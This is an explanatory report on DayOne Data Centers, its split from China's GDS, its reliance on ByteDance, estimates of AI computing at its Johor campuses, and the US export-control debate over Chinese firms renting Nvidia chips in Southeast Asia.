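# DayOne Data Centers and the debate over offshore computing for Chinese AI

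## What is DayOne, and who uses its data centers?

DayOne Data Centers is a Singapore-based company that builds large data centers and leases them to technology firms. It began as the international arm of GDS Holdings, a Chinese data center operator. Most of its revenue comes from Malaysia, and its main campuses are in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. DayOne became part of a US policy argument because Chinese companies could use data centers in Southeast Asia to access American AI chips that they could not buy at home.

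The argument goes back to October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, began to require a license for shipments of the most powerful AI chips to China. Export controls require sellers to get government permission before supplying certain goods, software or technology to certain places or users, or for certain uses. A year later BIS extended the license requirement to buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, wherever the chips were going. Under both rules, the requirement depended on where a chip was delivered and who received it. But Chinese engineers can use chips abroad without receiving them. An engineer in Beijing can log in to a chip in Malaysia, and in a 2025 case Chinese engineers carried hard drives of data to Malaysia and trained AI models on servers there. Using chips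 in another country over a network, or by renting them there, is usually called remote access.

BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips are powerful enough to control. TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it works on. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter values, so multiplying by their length puts different chips on one scale. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI models, does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). At 16 bits it does half as many operations per second, so its TPP is the same. The main threshold in the October 2023 rules was 4,800.

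### Landlord, chip owner and user

Running AI in a data center requires a building with power and cooling, servers with chips, and a user for the computing. One company can provide all three, but in Southeast Asia they are often split among three companies. Most of the confusion about DayOne comes from mixing up these companies' roles.

DayOne is a wholesale data center operator, which means it leases buildings, power and cooling by the megawatt to tenants who install and run their own servers. 智东西's *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the prospectus DayOne filed for a US share offering, reports that contracts usually run 10 to 15 years on take-or-pay terms. The tenant pays for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it, and generally covers the electricity bill as well. DayOne pays for the land, construction, power equipment and cooling, but in this arrangement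 it doesn't buy or import the chips.

The servers may belong to the tenant that uses them or to a neocloud, a company that owns or leases AI chips and rents out computing time on them. In a project on the Indonesian island of Batam, the data center company, the neocloud and the main user are all separate. DayOne is developing the campus with Firmus, an Australian neocloud that Nvidia backs. Firmus plans to install at least 170,000 advanced chips there, and Meta will reportedly be the main user, according to 金融界's *字节御用数据中心，要IPO了* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The buildings, leases and chips could all be the same if the main user were a Chinese company.

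One of DayOne's smaller tenants was Speedmatrix, a unit of the Singaporean company Megaspeed, which is one of many neoclouds in the region that provide remote connections for Chinese customers. Speedmatrix rented 18 megawatts from DayOne, according to unnamed people cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). DayOne moved to end the contracts in November 2026.

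US law can apply to a company even if it is only the landlord. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (February 2026), a law firm's guide, places data centers, their customers and their suppliers on "the front lines of national security laws". In the firm's view, all of them must check whom they are dealing with if they want access to controlled technology. This duty of care is much less strict than needing a license to lease out a building.

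### From GDS subsidiary to separate company

GDS is the largest data center operator in China outside the three big telecom carriers, and 金融界 puts its share of that market at close to 20%. Tencent and Alibaba became customers in 2014, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, did in 2020. When Chinese internet companies expanded abroad, GDS did too. In 2021 it acquired land at Nusajaya Tech Park in Johor and at Nongsa Digital Park on Batam. In May 2022 it registered a new company for its business outside mainland China, incorporated in the Cayman Islands and headquartered in Singapore. The new company soon took the name GDS International, and its Nusajaya campus opened in August 2023.

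The timing suited ByteDance because spending on TikTok Shop, the app's shopping service, more than quadrupled in Southeast Asia in 2022, to US$4.4 billion. But TikTok was under growing pressure from regulators abroad, and 金融界 links GDS's decision to split off the international unit to that pressure and to wider US-China tension.

GDS gave up control of the unit that became DayOne through a series of share sales. The unit raised US$1.9 billion from outside investors in two rounds during 2024. GDS held about 52.7% after the first and 35.6% after the second, in December. Reuters' *Data centre operator DayOne aims to raise over 1 billion* (2025) reported that GDS then stopped including the unit in its consolidated accounts and had no right to appoint most of its board. The unit was renamed DayOne on January 1, 2025. A third round, which closed in 2026, raised another US$4.5 billion. DayOne said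 that two existing investors, the American firm Coatue and the Asian firm Hillhouse, led the round, and that Indonesia's sovereign wealth fund was among the new investors. DayOne also bought back some of GDS's shares. Coatue and Hillhouse now hold about 19.5% each and GDS about 19.4%.

It is debatable whether DayOne is still a Chinese company. Asia Tech Review's *DayOne* uses the phrase "Singapore flip" in its headline, a term for a business with a Chinese parent that re-emerges with a Singaporean identity. DayOne told Reuters by email that it is outside GDS's corporate structure and has its own management, board and investors. The ownership figures mostly support DayOne's account. GDS keeps a large minority stake and shares some history with DayOne's biggest customer, but it is only the third-largest shareholder.

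US regulators decide whether a company is Chinese by where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). GDS's 19.4% stake in DayOne would not ordinarily make it a parent. For export controls, it therefore matters more who rents from DayOne, whether or not GDS keeps its shares.

### Why Johor

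Singapore is the natural place in the region for a data center because so many undersea cables and corporate networks meet there, but it is small and short of power. The government paused approvals for new data centers in 2019 and later resumed them through a pilot scheme with limited capacity. GDS won a place in the pilot in 2023, and its building is due to have about 20 megawatts, far less than the company has built across the strait.

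DayOne markets Singapore, Johor and Batam as one regional platform called SIJORI, short for Singapore, Johor and the Riau islands. Singapore provides the network connections, Johor has cheap land and electricity, and Batam has more room to expand. Johor is close enough to Singapore that data travels between them with little delay. The company claims about a third of the data center market in the three places, measured by booked capacity. 智东西 reports that DayOne uses prefabricated modules to deliver data centers in 8.5 to 12 months, and that its costs are some 20% to 30% below the average of competitors such as Equinix and Digital Realty.

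The two Johor campuses, at Nusajaya and Kempas, now matter to Malaysia's power system. In June 2026, DayOne's chief executive, Jamie Khoo, described the company as the largest customer of TNB, the national electricity utility. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. In October, a group of seven banks added RM15 billion to DayOne's Johor financing, doubling it to RM30 billion (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*).

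### Capacity and customers

According to Reuters' *DayOne Data Centers files for US IPO* (2026), DayOne filed its prospectus with US regulators on October 5, 2026. It has since put the offering on hold. The company and the press measure DayOne's size in several ways, and the largest figure is nearly five times what is currently running.

| Measure | What it counts | Amount in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
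| Billed | Capacity that customers already pay for | 666 MW in June; over 1,000 MW by mid-October |
| In service | Finished capacity | About 962 MW in September |
| Under construction | Capacity that DayOne is building | About 1,328 MW in September |
| Booked | Capacity under contract | About 2,300 MW in September |
| Reserved | Further capacity that customers have set aside | 1,100 MW in October |
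| Total resources | Everything DayOne has in hand to develop | About 4,600 MW in September |

The finished capacity and the capacity under construction add up to 2,290 megawatts, almost exactly the amount booked. If the two totals cover the same sites, DayOne has tenants for nearly everything it has built or is building. DayOne (2026) announced in October that its billed capacity had passed 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). At the end of 2024 it was only 121 megawatts, according to 睿思网's *DayOne将马来西亚融资额度提升至72亿美元，已计费容量突破1GW* (2026).

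DayOne's revenue rose from US$178 million in 2024 to US$484 million in 2025, and reached US$512 million in the first half of 2026. The company still loses money. 郑 (2026), in *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？*, put its spending on land, buildings and equipment in that half-year at US$3.11 billion, about six times its revenue. Lenders and shareholders cover the difference because they expect tenants to keep paying for 10 or 15 years, so it matters a great deal who those tenants are.

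DayOne has only 15 customers under contract, and one of them provided 69.4% of its revenue in 2025 and 69.2% in the first half of 2026. DayOne's prospectus describes this customer, without naming it, as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform. The Information, a US technology news site, identified it as ByteDance. The second-largest customer, which the press has identified as the American software and cloud company Oracle, increased its share of revenue from 12.3% to 15.1% over the same period. GDS's largest customer brings in about 30% of its revenue, which is already enough to count as dependence on one customer.

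ByteDance's share of DayOne's business should fall. It had committed to 838 megawatts by September 2026, a little over a third of DayOne's booked capacity, and The Information reported that it makes up less than half of the contracts for 2027. The 838 megawatts are spread across Malaysia, Thailand and Finland. DayOne has developed 281 megawatts in the Finnish towns of Kouvola and Lahti, and one customer has booked all of it. TikTok has announced data centers in the same two towns to hold European users' data, which 金融界 takes as a sign that TikTok is the tenant. If so, Malaysia and Thailand together account for about 557 megawatts of ByteDance's commitment.

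The Information reported, according to 智东西, that ByteDance uses the leased capacity to serve video and process e-commerce transactions. That is entirely believable given TikTok's traffic, since storing and streaming video takes enormous numbers of ordinary servers, which US rules on AI chips don't cover. But ByteDance is also one of China's leading AI developers, and the reported uses don't establish which servers are installed there.

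A tenant's megawatts also don't show whether it is training AI, because they measure only the electricity available to it, which can power video servers as well as H100s. Even a firm count of AI chips would not settle the question, because TikTok's recommender system, which picks the next video, can also run on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats this use as harmless, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) leaves commercial recommender systems out of the new license requirement for data centers that serve Chinese companies. It is also unclear who uses Oracle's share, because Oracle rents computing to other companies.

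### How much AI computing is at Nusajaya?

The most detailed public estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. *DayOne Nusajaya*, an entry in the group's data center directory, puts the campus at 473 megawatts of IT power (the power that reaches the servers) and 584,000 H100-equivalents as of October 2, 2026. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip, so a faster chip counts as more than one. At about 15,800 TPP each, 584,000 H100-equivalents come to roughly 9.2 billion TPP.

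Nobody at Epoch AI counted chips. The researchers look at satellite and drone images to see which buildings are finished, estimate the power of each from its cooling equipment, and check the result against what DayOne has disclosed. Then they work out how much computing that power would support, given the chips available at the time and their efficiency. Their record of the campus goes like this:

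- Land clearing began in June 2023.
- By the end of 2024 two buildings were running, with 50 megawatts and 34,000 H100-equivalents. DayOne's own figures for Johor support the power estimate.
- By January 2026 four more looked complete, for a total of 240 megawatts and 282,000 H100-equivalents.
- In early April the last four still had construction work at the edges. Epoch AI allowed three months to finish them and three more to reach full capacity, which gives the October total.

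The headline figure of 473 megawatts is a projection. The latest satellite image in the entry dates from March 27, 2026, and nearly half of the capacity is based on an assumed construction schedule.

The choice of chip affects the estimate even more. Epoch AI assumes that the campus uses H100s and the newer Nvidia B300. Between the end of 2024 and October 2026, power rose less than tenfold, but estimated computing rose about seventeenfold because Epoch AI assumes that the later buildings use more efficient chips. If the whole campus had the same ratio of computing to power as the first two buildings, its 473 megawatts would amount to only about 322,000 H100-equivalents.

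Epoch AI also counts all ten of these buildings, which make up the second phase of the campus, as AI computing, based on a report that this phase was the first in the region able to support it on a large scale. It excludes the three buildings in the first phase. The estimate could be much too high, because a building that can support AI servers may hold other kinds. It could also be somewhat low if the first phase contains AI chips.

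The revenue figures give some reason to think that ByteDance has servers in the buildings Epoch AI counted. Malaysia brought in 87% of DayOne's revenue in the first half of 2026. Even if all the revenue from other countries came from ByteDance, the company would still account for nearly two thirds of the Malaysian revenue. DayOne reported 390 megawatts in service in Johor at the end of January. Subtracting the 240 megawatts Epoch AI counted in the second phase leaves 150 for the first phase and Kempas. If rents were similar across the sites, ByteDance's share would be about 250 megawatts, more than the first phase and Kempas could hold. This is rough arithmetic, since rents differ and capacity grew during those months. But if ByteDance does have servers in the second phase, then either part of that phase is not used for AI or ByteDance does some AI computing there.

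Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown. The owner is probably not DayOne, because the estimated capital cost of the second phase, US$17.9 billion, is well above the US$12.8 billion in total assets that DayOne reported in June. Since late 2023, ByteDance would have needed a US license to take delivery of H100s or B300s in Malaysia. If ByteDance is using such chips at Nusajaya, they most likely belong to a third company that bought them legally and rents them out.

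## How did Chinese companies train AI on restricted chips in Malaysia?

Chinese companies rented chips already in Malaysian data centers, usually through intermediaries. The most detailed public account is *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article about a Chinese AI developer that flew its training data to Malaysia in suitcases.

### The hard-drive case

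The developer, which the article doesn't name, began using a Malaysian data center in July 2024 through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its vendors then began checking more strictly who used their chips. Late that year, the data center asked the developer to work through a Malaysian entity instead, which both companies thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

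The engineers spent more than eight weeks in China refining the data and adjusting the training program, because they knew it would be hard to make big changes once the data was abroad. In early March 2025, four of them flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with a suitcase containing 15 hard drives. They had packed all the drives together on a trip the year before, but this time they split them up to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs.

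At the data center, the engineers fed the data into about 300 rented servers with advanced Nvidia chips. Huang and Lin don't give the model or number of chips, but Nvidia's standard AI servers hold eight each, which would make about 2,400. The chips stayed in Malaysia, and the engineers later flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, roughly a hundredth of the data they had brought. The results included the AI model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output.

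The engineers moved the data in suitcases because they expected that sending it over the internet could take months. That estimate is reasonable if the connection was slow. Sending 80 terabytes takes about 74 days at a steady 100 megabits per second, and about a week at 1 gigabit per second.

The 60 drives held 80 terabytes in total, or about 1.3 terabytes each. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* counted 80 terabytes per drive, for a total of 4.8 petabytes (4,800 terabytes), and other outlets repeated that figure. The largest hard drives on sale at the time held less than 40 terabytes.

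Huang and Lin don't name the data center either, or say which part of Malaysia it was in. Nothing in their article connects the case to DayOne. Johor alone had 12 operating data centers at the end of 2024.

### Other rented servers

The same reporters described two more deals. Early in 2025, a Beijing technology firm took over a lease on 200 AI servers that a Malaysian data center had set aside for an American cloud company. At eight chips per server, that is about 1,600 chips. In the other deal, a Malaysian investor put US$5 million into a fund that buys and leases out AI servers. The fund's manager found customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data center in Malaysia. The investor said he was told to "move fast before the rules tighten up".

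Much larger companies were renting too. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training AI models in Southeast Asian data centers to access Nvidia's best chips. Asia Times, which relays the report, gives no chip count for either company.

ByteDance provides more than two thirds of DayOne's revenue, but the Financial Times report doesn't establish that it trained its models in DayOne's buildings. ByteDance has other sites in Johor, and Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* lists it among the companies building large AI computing facilities at Sedenak Tech Park, which is not one of DayOne's two campuses in the state. ByteDance does use its computing in the region for more than video and shopping, according to the Financial Times report.

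### How DayOne entered the story

DayOne appeared in coverage of Chinese access to chips in September 2025, three months after the hard-drive story. The Star ran a Reuters article, *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access*, that was mostly about Malaysia's limited power and water and pressure from Washington, but also covered GDS's spin-off of DayOne.

The reporters described DayOne's spin-off as happening while the US was targeting China's AI capabilities, which suggests a motive but doesn't document one. Lee Ting Han, an official who coordinates data center development in Johor, thought Chinese firms were probably "rebranding" to widen their client base because they could see where trade tensions were heading. Jamie Khoo, DayOne's chief executive, had given a different explanation in July. She said the company had always intended to separate from its parent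 because the two operate under different regulatory regimes.

The dates partly support both explanations. GDS registered the separate company in May 2022, five months before the first US controls on AI chips, which fits Khoo's account. But GDS gave up its majority only in 2024, after BIS had extended the license requirement to companies with a Chinese parent. By then, a data center company hoping to attract American tenants had an obvious reason to stop being a Chinese subsidiary. Neither explanation is evidence of what the tenants did with their servers, and nobody in the article said that a Chinese company had trained AI at a DayOne site.

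Gary Wojtaszek, a director of both GDS and DayOne, told Asia Times in 2026 that Chinese companies can't import restricted chips but "you can export your data to train your model" and then bring the model back. He was talking about the limits of US rules in general and did not say that DayOne's tenants were doing this.

### Why renting was legal and smuggling was not

Because US controls applied to the delivery of chips, a company with no Chinese headquarters or parent could generally import Nvidia chips into Malaysia in 2025 and rent them to Chinese customers without a US license. The controls also didn't cover bringing hard drives into Malaysia or taking the trained model out. Nvidia treats such business as allowed in its terms. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information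 about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services.

Some of the rentals may still have been illegal. According to Asia Times, the Wall Street Journal said that the hard-drive case did not appear to break any law, but Huang and Lin wrote more cautiously that the layers of intermediaries leave it "opaque" whether anyone is violating US rules or guidance. For example, if the company that took delivery of the servers had a Chinese parent, it would have needed a license even though the chips stayed in Malaysia. In May 2025, the US government had warned American companies to take steps to prevent customers from training Chinese AI models on their chips. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, an October 2025 investigation, called the data centers that Chinese companies have built in Southeast Asia a "legal gray area" and contrasted them with illegal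 smuggling networks.

Smuggling means physically moving restricted chips into China without a license. The amounts in reported cases vary enormously:

- C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about US$13.4 million in total. C4ADS believes that its findings understate the problem, since it could count only the chips mentioned in the records it had.
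- US prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro worked with a Southeast Asian company and a series of brokers to divert AI chips. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) cites unnamed people who put the value of the servers in the billions of dollars and said that Alibaba was one of several end customers.

A third case, in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to trace servers. In early 2025 the authorities charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying about the final destination of servers they had bought. The servers had gone to Malaysia, but the minister K. Shanmugam said he did not know whether that was their last stop, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). If it was, the buyers may have deceived a supplier without any chips reaching China. The charge was fraud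 because Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' export controls. Singapore charged another executive in November 2026 over purchases of 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

### Malaysia's inquiry and chip permits

Malaysia's trade ministry responded to the hard-drive story within a week. In Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), an article by the news agency AFP, the ministry said it was checking with other agencies whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. It added that Malaysia did not classify servers with Nvidia chips as controlled goods and that data centers were free to make their own commercial decisions. The relevant law is the Strategic Trade Act 2010, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysian data centres not impacted by Nvidia chip uproar*. The ministry still advised companies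 to respect other countries' export controls to avoid secondary sanctions, which are penalties on foreign firms for dealing with a sanctioned party.

Free Malaysia Today also quotes MIDF Research, a Malaysian investment research house, which believed the engineers had used an older generation of chips rather than Nvidia's then-new GB200. That was a guess, and older chips could still have been restricted, because US controls had covered the A100 and H100 since October 2022.

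It is unclear how the inquiry ended. Press reports of the trade ministry's November 2026 statement on AI chips don't mention a result.

In July 2025, a month after the inquiry began, Malaysia started requiring a permit to export, re-export, transship or transit high-performance American AI chips, in order to prevent smuggling. The engineers in the hard-drive case would not have needed a permit, because they took only data out of the country. Bringing chips into Malaysia still doesn't require one (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*).

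Malaysia doesn't require data centers to disclose who uses them. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, Teoh reports. That estimate is hard to check without disclosure, and it includes ordinary servers as well as AI chips. The government has tried to stay neutral between the US and China, so its rules help keep American chips from being shipped to China but let Chinese customers rent them.

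### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore neocloud whose Malaysian unit rented space from DayOne, is under investigation in the US over whether its chips ended up in China. It denies wrongdoing.

The company split off in 2023 from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, and quickly bought US$2 billion of Nvidia chips, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, which summarizes the New York Times investigation. C4ADS cites press reports that the company became Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, bringing in US$4.6 billion by 2025. C4ADS also traced a network of owners with possible ties to China, but did not establish who controls the company.

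According to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), an account of a Bloomberg report, US investigators are looking into whether Megaspeed smuggled chips into China by moving them there without a license. They are also looking into whether it is a Chinese company in practice, despite its Singapore registration. If Megaspeed is Chinese in practice, it could have broken US rules simply by taking delivery of the chips, even if all of them are still in Malaysia.

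The main public evidence for the first possibility is Bloomberg's December 2025 report that Megaspeed had imported far more Nvidia hardware than appeared to be running in its known data centers. This gap is a good reason to investigate, but some of the missing chips could have been in storage or at sites the reporters didn't know about.

The American investigation began before any of this was public. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the main dates. The Commerce Department opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean law enforcement. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

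In a December 2025 statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), Megaspeed said that reviews by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia also said that the diversion claims had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked". This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed, unless Nvidia was just being cautious.

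The Malaysian ministry directly contradicted Megaspeed. On November 10, 2026, its minister said there was no investigation of Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later, the ministry said it had never cleared either company and that its visits to the data centers were routine monitoring. It added that it was working with customs to find out whether any of the imported chips had left the country (AsiaOne, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*, 2026). By November 19, a deputy minister had told parliament about a review of AI chip shipments (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

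Speedmatrix brings its own servers and chips into the data centers it rents, according to the ministry. Its landlords may not know how much hardware should be there. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A physical count could show whether chips are missing, but not who controls Megaspeed.

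In late November, without waiting for the census, BIS added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist whose members need a license to receive controlled American technology. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim that any had taken place. One of the other five, Apex, is reportedly an Alibaba subsidiary, and Alibaba says it never diverted restricted chips. BIS has not said which chips, if any, reached unauthorized users or which data centers they came from, so the listing is not evidence that chips went missing from a DayOne building.

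## Why did US rules leave remote access open, and who wanted it closed?

Remote access stayed open mainly because US export control law regulates the movement of items. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the chip rules, lets the government regulate exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Remote access involves none of these, because the chip stays where it is. BIS had already taken this view of cloud computing in a 2009 advisory opinion, which treated computing capacity provided over a network as a service because the provider ships nothing to the user. *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024), a note by the law firm Akin Gump, likewise said that the government could regulate exports of advanced chips but not foreigners' remote access to them.

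BIS did set some limits, warning in May 2025 that suppliers might need a license to provide chips to a foreign cloud company if they knew the company would use them to train AI for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Lawyers disagree about how much of the earlier renting was legal. BIS's November 2026 rule includes statements about the legal status of past deployments that Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable".

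### The AI diffusion rule

The Biden administration made its main attempt to deal with remote users a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed this requirement for buyers the bureau considered low-risk. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the US should not "offshore this critical technology" and that the world's AI should run "on American rails".

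The rule put countries in three tiers. Companies from the United States and 18 allies, such as Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could generally buy chips for use in those countries without a license if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained almost completely cut off. Malaysia was in the middle tier, as were Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and most other countries. Of the countries where DayOne has developed large campuses, only Finland was in the top tier.

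Each middle-tier country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. The US could double the cap for a government that gave security assurances, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Epoch AI's estimate for DayOne's Nusajaya campus alone is about twelve times the basic cap.

| Limit or estimate | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
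|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a license, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Cap for a middle-tier country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One nationally authorized operator in one country, late 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| The same operator in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |
| Estimate for Nusajaya, October 2026 | 9.2 billion | 584,000 |

Nusajaya might still have been possible under the rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the cap excluded chips delivered before 2025 and chips owned by trusted operators with separate authorizations. A company from almost anywhere except China and the other embargoed countries could apply for a national authorization, which came with its own allowance in each country. BIS set these allowances about a year behind the computing it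 expected the most advanced models to need. Several authorized operators could work in the same country, so three together could have owned all the chips in the Nusajaya estimate.

Companies from the favored countries could apply for a universal authorization instead. An American cloud company such as Oracle, reportedly DayOne's second-largest customer, could then have put up to 7% of its total AI computing in Malaysia. To own all the computing in the Nusajaya estimate within that limit, it would have needed more than 8 million H100-equivalents worldwide.

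The owner of the chips had to apply, which at Nusajaya probably means a tenant or a neocloud. If the applicant could not vouch for everything itself, it had to name the other companies involved in the data center, and BIS could ask them for written assurances. DayOne might therefore have had to give BIS such assurances about the security of its buildings. The rules on Chinese ownership and influence applied to the authorized operator and its parents and subsidiaries, so they would have covered GDS's stake in DayOne, then 35.6%, only if DayOne had owned or operated the chips.

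### What the diffusion rule allowed remote users to do

The rule put few limits on Chinese companies that rented chips. Authorized operators needed permission to rent computing to companies from outside the favored countries, including Chinese and Malaysian companies, but only for training the largest AI models, those that required at least 10^26 calculations. BIS also exempted models whose developers publish the parameters, usually called weights, as several leading Chinese developers do.

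The hard-drive case shows how high the threshold was. If the engineers' roughly 2,400 rented chips were H100s running at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, the chips would have needed more than three years to do 10^26 calculations. The rule would have made it harder for the servers' owner to buy that many H100s, since the number exceeds the yearly limit for small orders. But it would not have banned a training run of that size for a Chinese customer.

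Operators could also rent out chips for inference, which means running a trained model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it would prohibit this only if it put "equivalent restrictions" on computing in the United States. BIS was cautious partly because Chinese companies could also rent from American data centers, so a ban that covered only Malaysia would have sent some of that business to the US without denying anyone the computing.

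BIS got around the distinction between goods and services for the largest closed models by making their weights a controlled item. The control applied even to weights that a foreign company had trained abroad, if it had used chips covered by US rules. A Chinese company could then have needed a license to take such a model home from Malaysia, and BIS would normally have refused it. The requirement would have been very hard to enforce, because weights fit on a few hard drives.

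The reporting requirements might have mattered more for Malaysia. Twice a year, nationally authorized operators had to give BIS an inventory of their chips and a list of current customers. Malaysia has no such disclosure rule, so the US would have learned much more about who was using the chips there.

### A year and a half without a clear rule

Companies were supposed to start complying on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS also promised to rescind it formally and issue a replacement. The agency said the rule would stifle American innovation, burden companies with new requirements, and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

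Those reasons closely matched the objections of industry and US allies. *The Parting Blow*, an analysis by another law firm, ArentFox Schiff, notes that many American technology companies had warned of disruption and harm before BIS published the rule. Ken Glueck, then an executive at Oracle, argued that the rule would hand much of the world market to Chinese competitors. Oracle had an interest in making that argument because it rents out computing in many of the countries the rule would have capped.

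BIS took until November 2026 to remove most of the rule, and Morrison Foerster says it was unclear in the meantime which parts still applied. One problem was that the diffusion rule had rewritten the October 2023 clause on companies with a Chinese parent to cover a weaker class of processors, because the new worldwide license already covered the most powerful ones. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide license, the text no longer made clear what applied to a Chinese subsidiary buying H100s in Malaysia.

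On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department said that license requirements for China-headquartered companies also apply to their overseas subsidiaries. A ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia therefore could not avoid the controls by taking delivery of chips there, but it could still rent chips from a non-Chinese owner. The statement also did not help identify companies whose real owners were in doubt, such as Megaspeed.

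In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a narrower rule restricting AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, mainly to stop smuggling to China. American companies could have kept shipping there without a license for some months. The department did not issue the rule at the time, and license requirements for shipments would have affected renting only indirectly. BIS could have asked a buyer about its customers before approving an order, but it could not have done so for chips already in the country.

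### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress wanted to change the law itself. The House passed an early version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it didn't become law. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a new version in April 2025. U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) lists two Democrats and three other Republicans as original sponsors. One of those Republicans, John Moolenaar, chairs the House Select Committee on China.

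The bill would add remote access to the activities that the 2018 law lets the government control. The amended text in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines remote access as a foreign person using a controlled item "through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service". The user must be in a different place from the item, and the Commerce Secretary must determine that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The bill would not ban anything by itself. The Commerce Department would still have to write the rules and keep the relevant committees informed while doing so.

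The definition covers any foreign person, although Michael Baumgartner, a Republican cosponsor, told the House that it concerned users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It does not cover people who use the chips on site. The engineers in the hard-drive case were inside the Malaysian data center with the servers, so they were not using the chips remotely under this definition unless they or their colleagues also connected from elsewhere. A Chinese company might have avoided the control by flying its engineers to the data center.

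Supporters mainly argued that the rules should treat renting a chip the same as buying one. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, said "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". A company can do the same training on a rented chip as on one it owns. Baumgartner said the government should be able to stop uses such as surveillance, cyberattacks and training AI to help make weapons of mass destruction. Nobody in the debate presented a case in which a Chinese company had rented chips for such a purpose.

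Democrats supported the bill partly to criticize President Trump. Gabe Amo of Rhode Island called the diffusion rule imperfect but said ending it without a replacement had left no clear safeguards against remote access.

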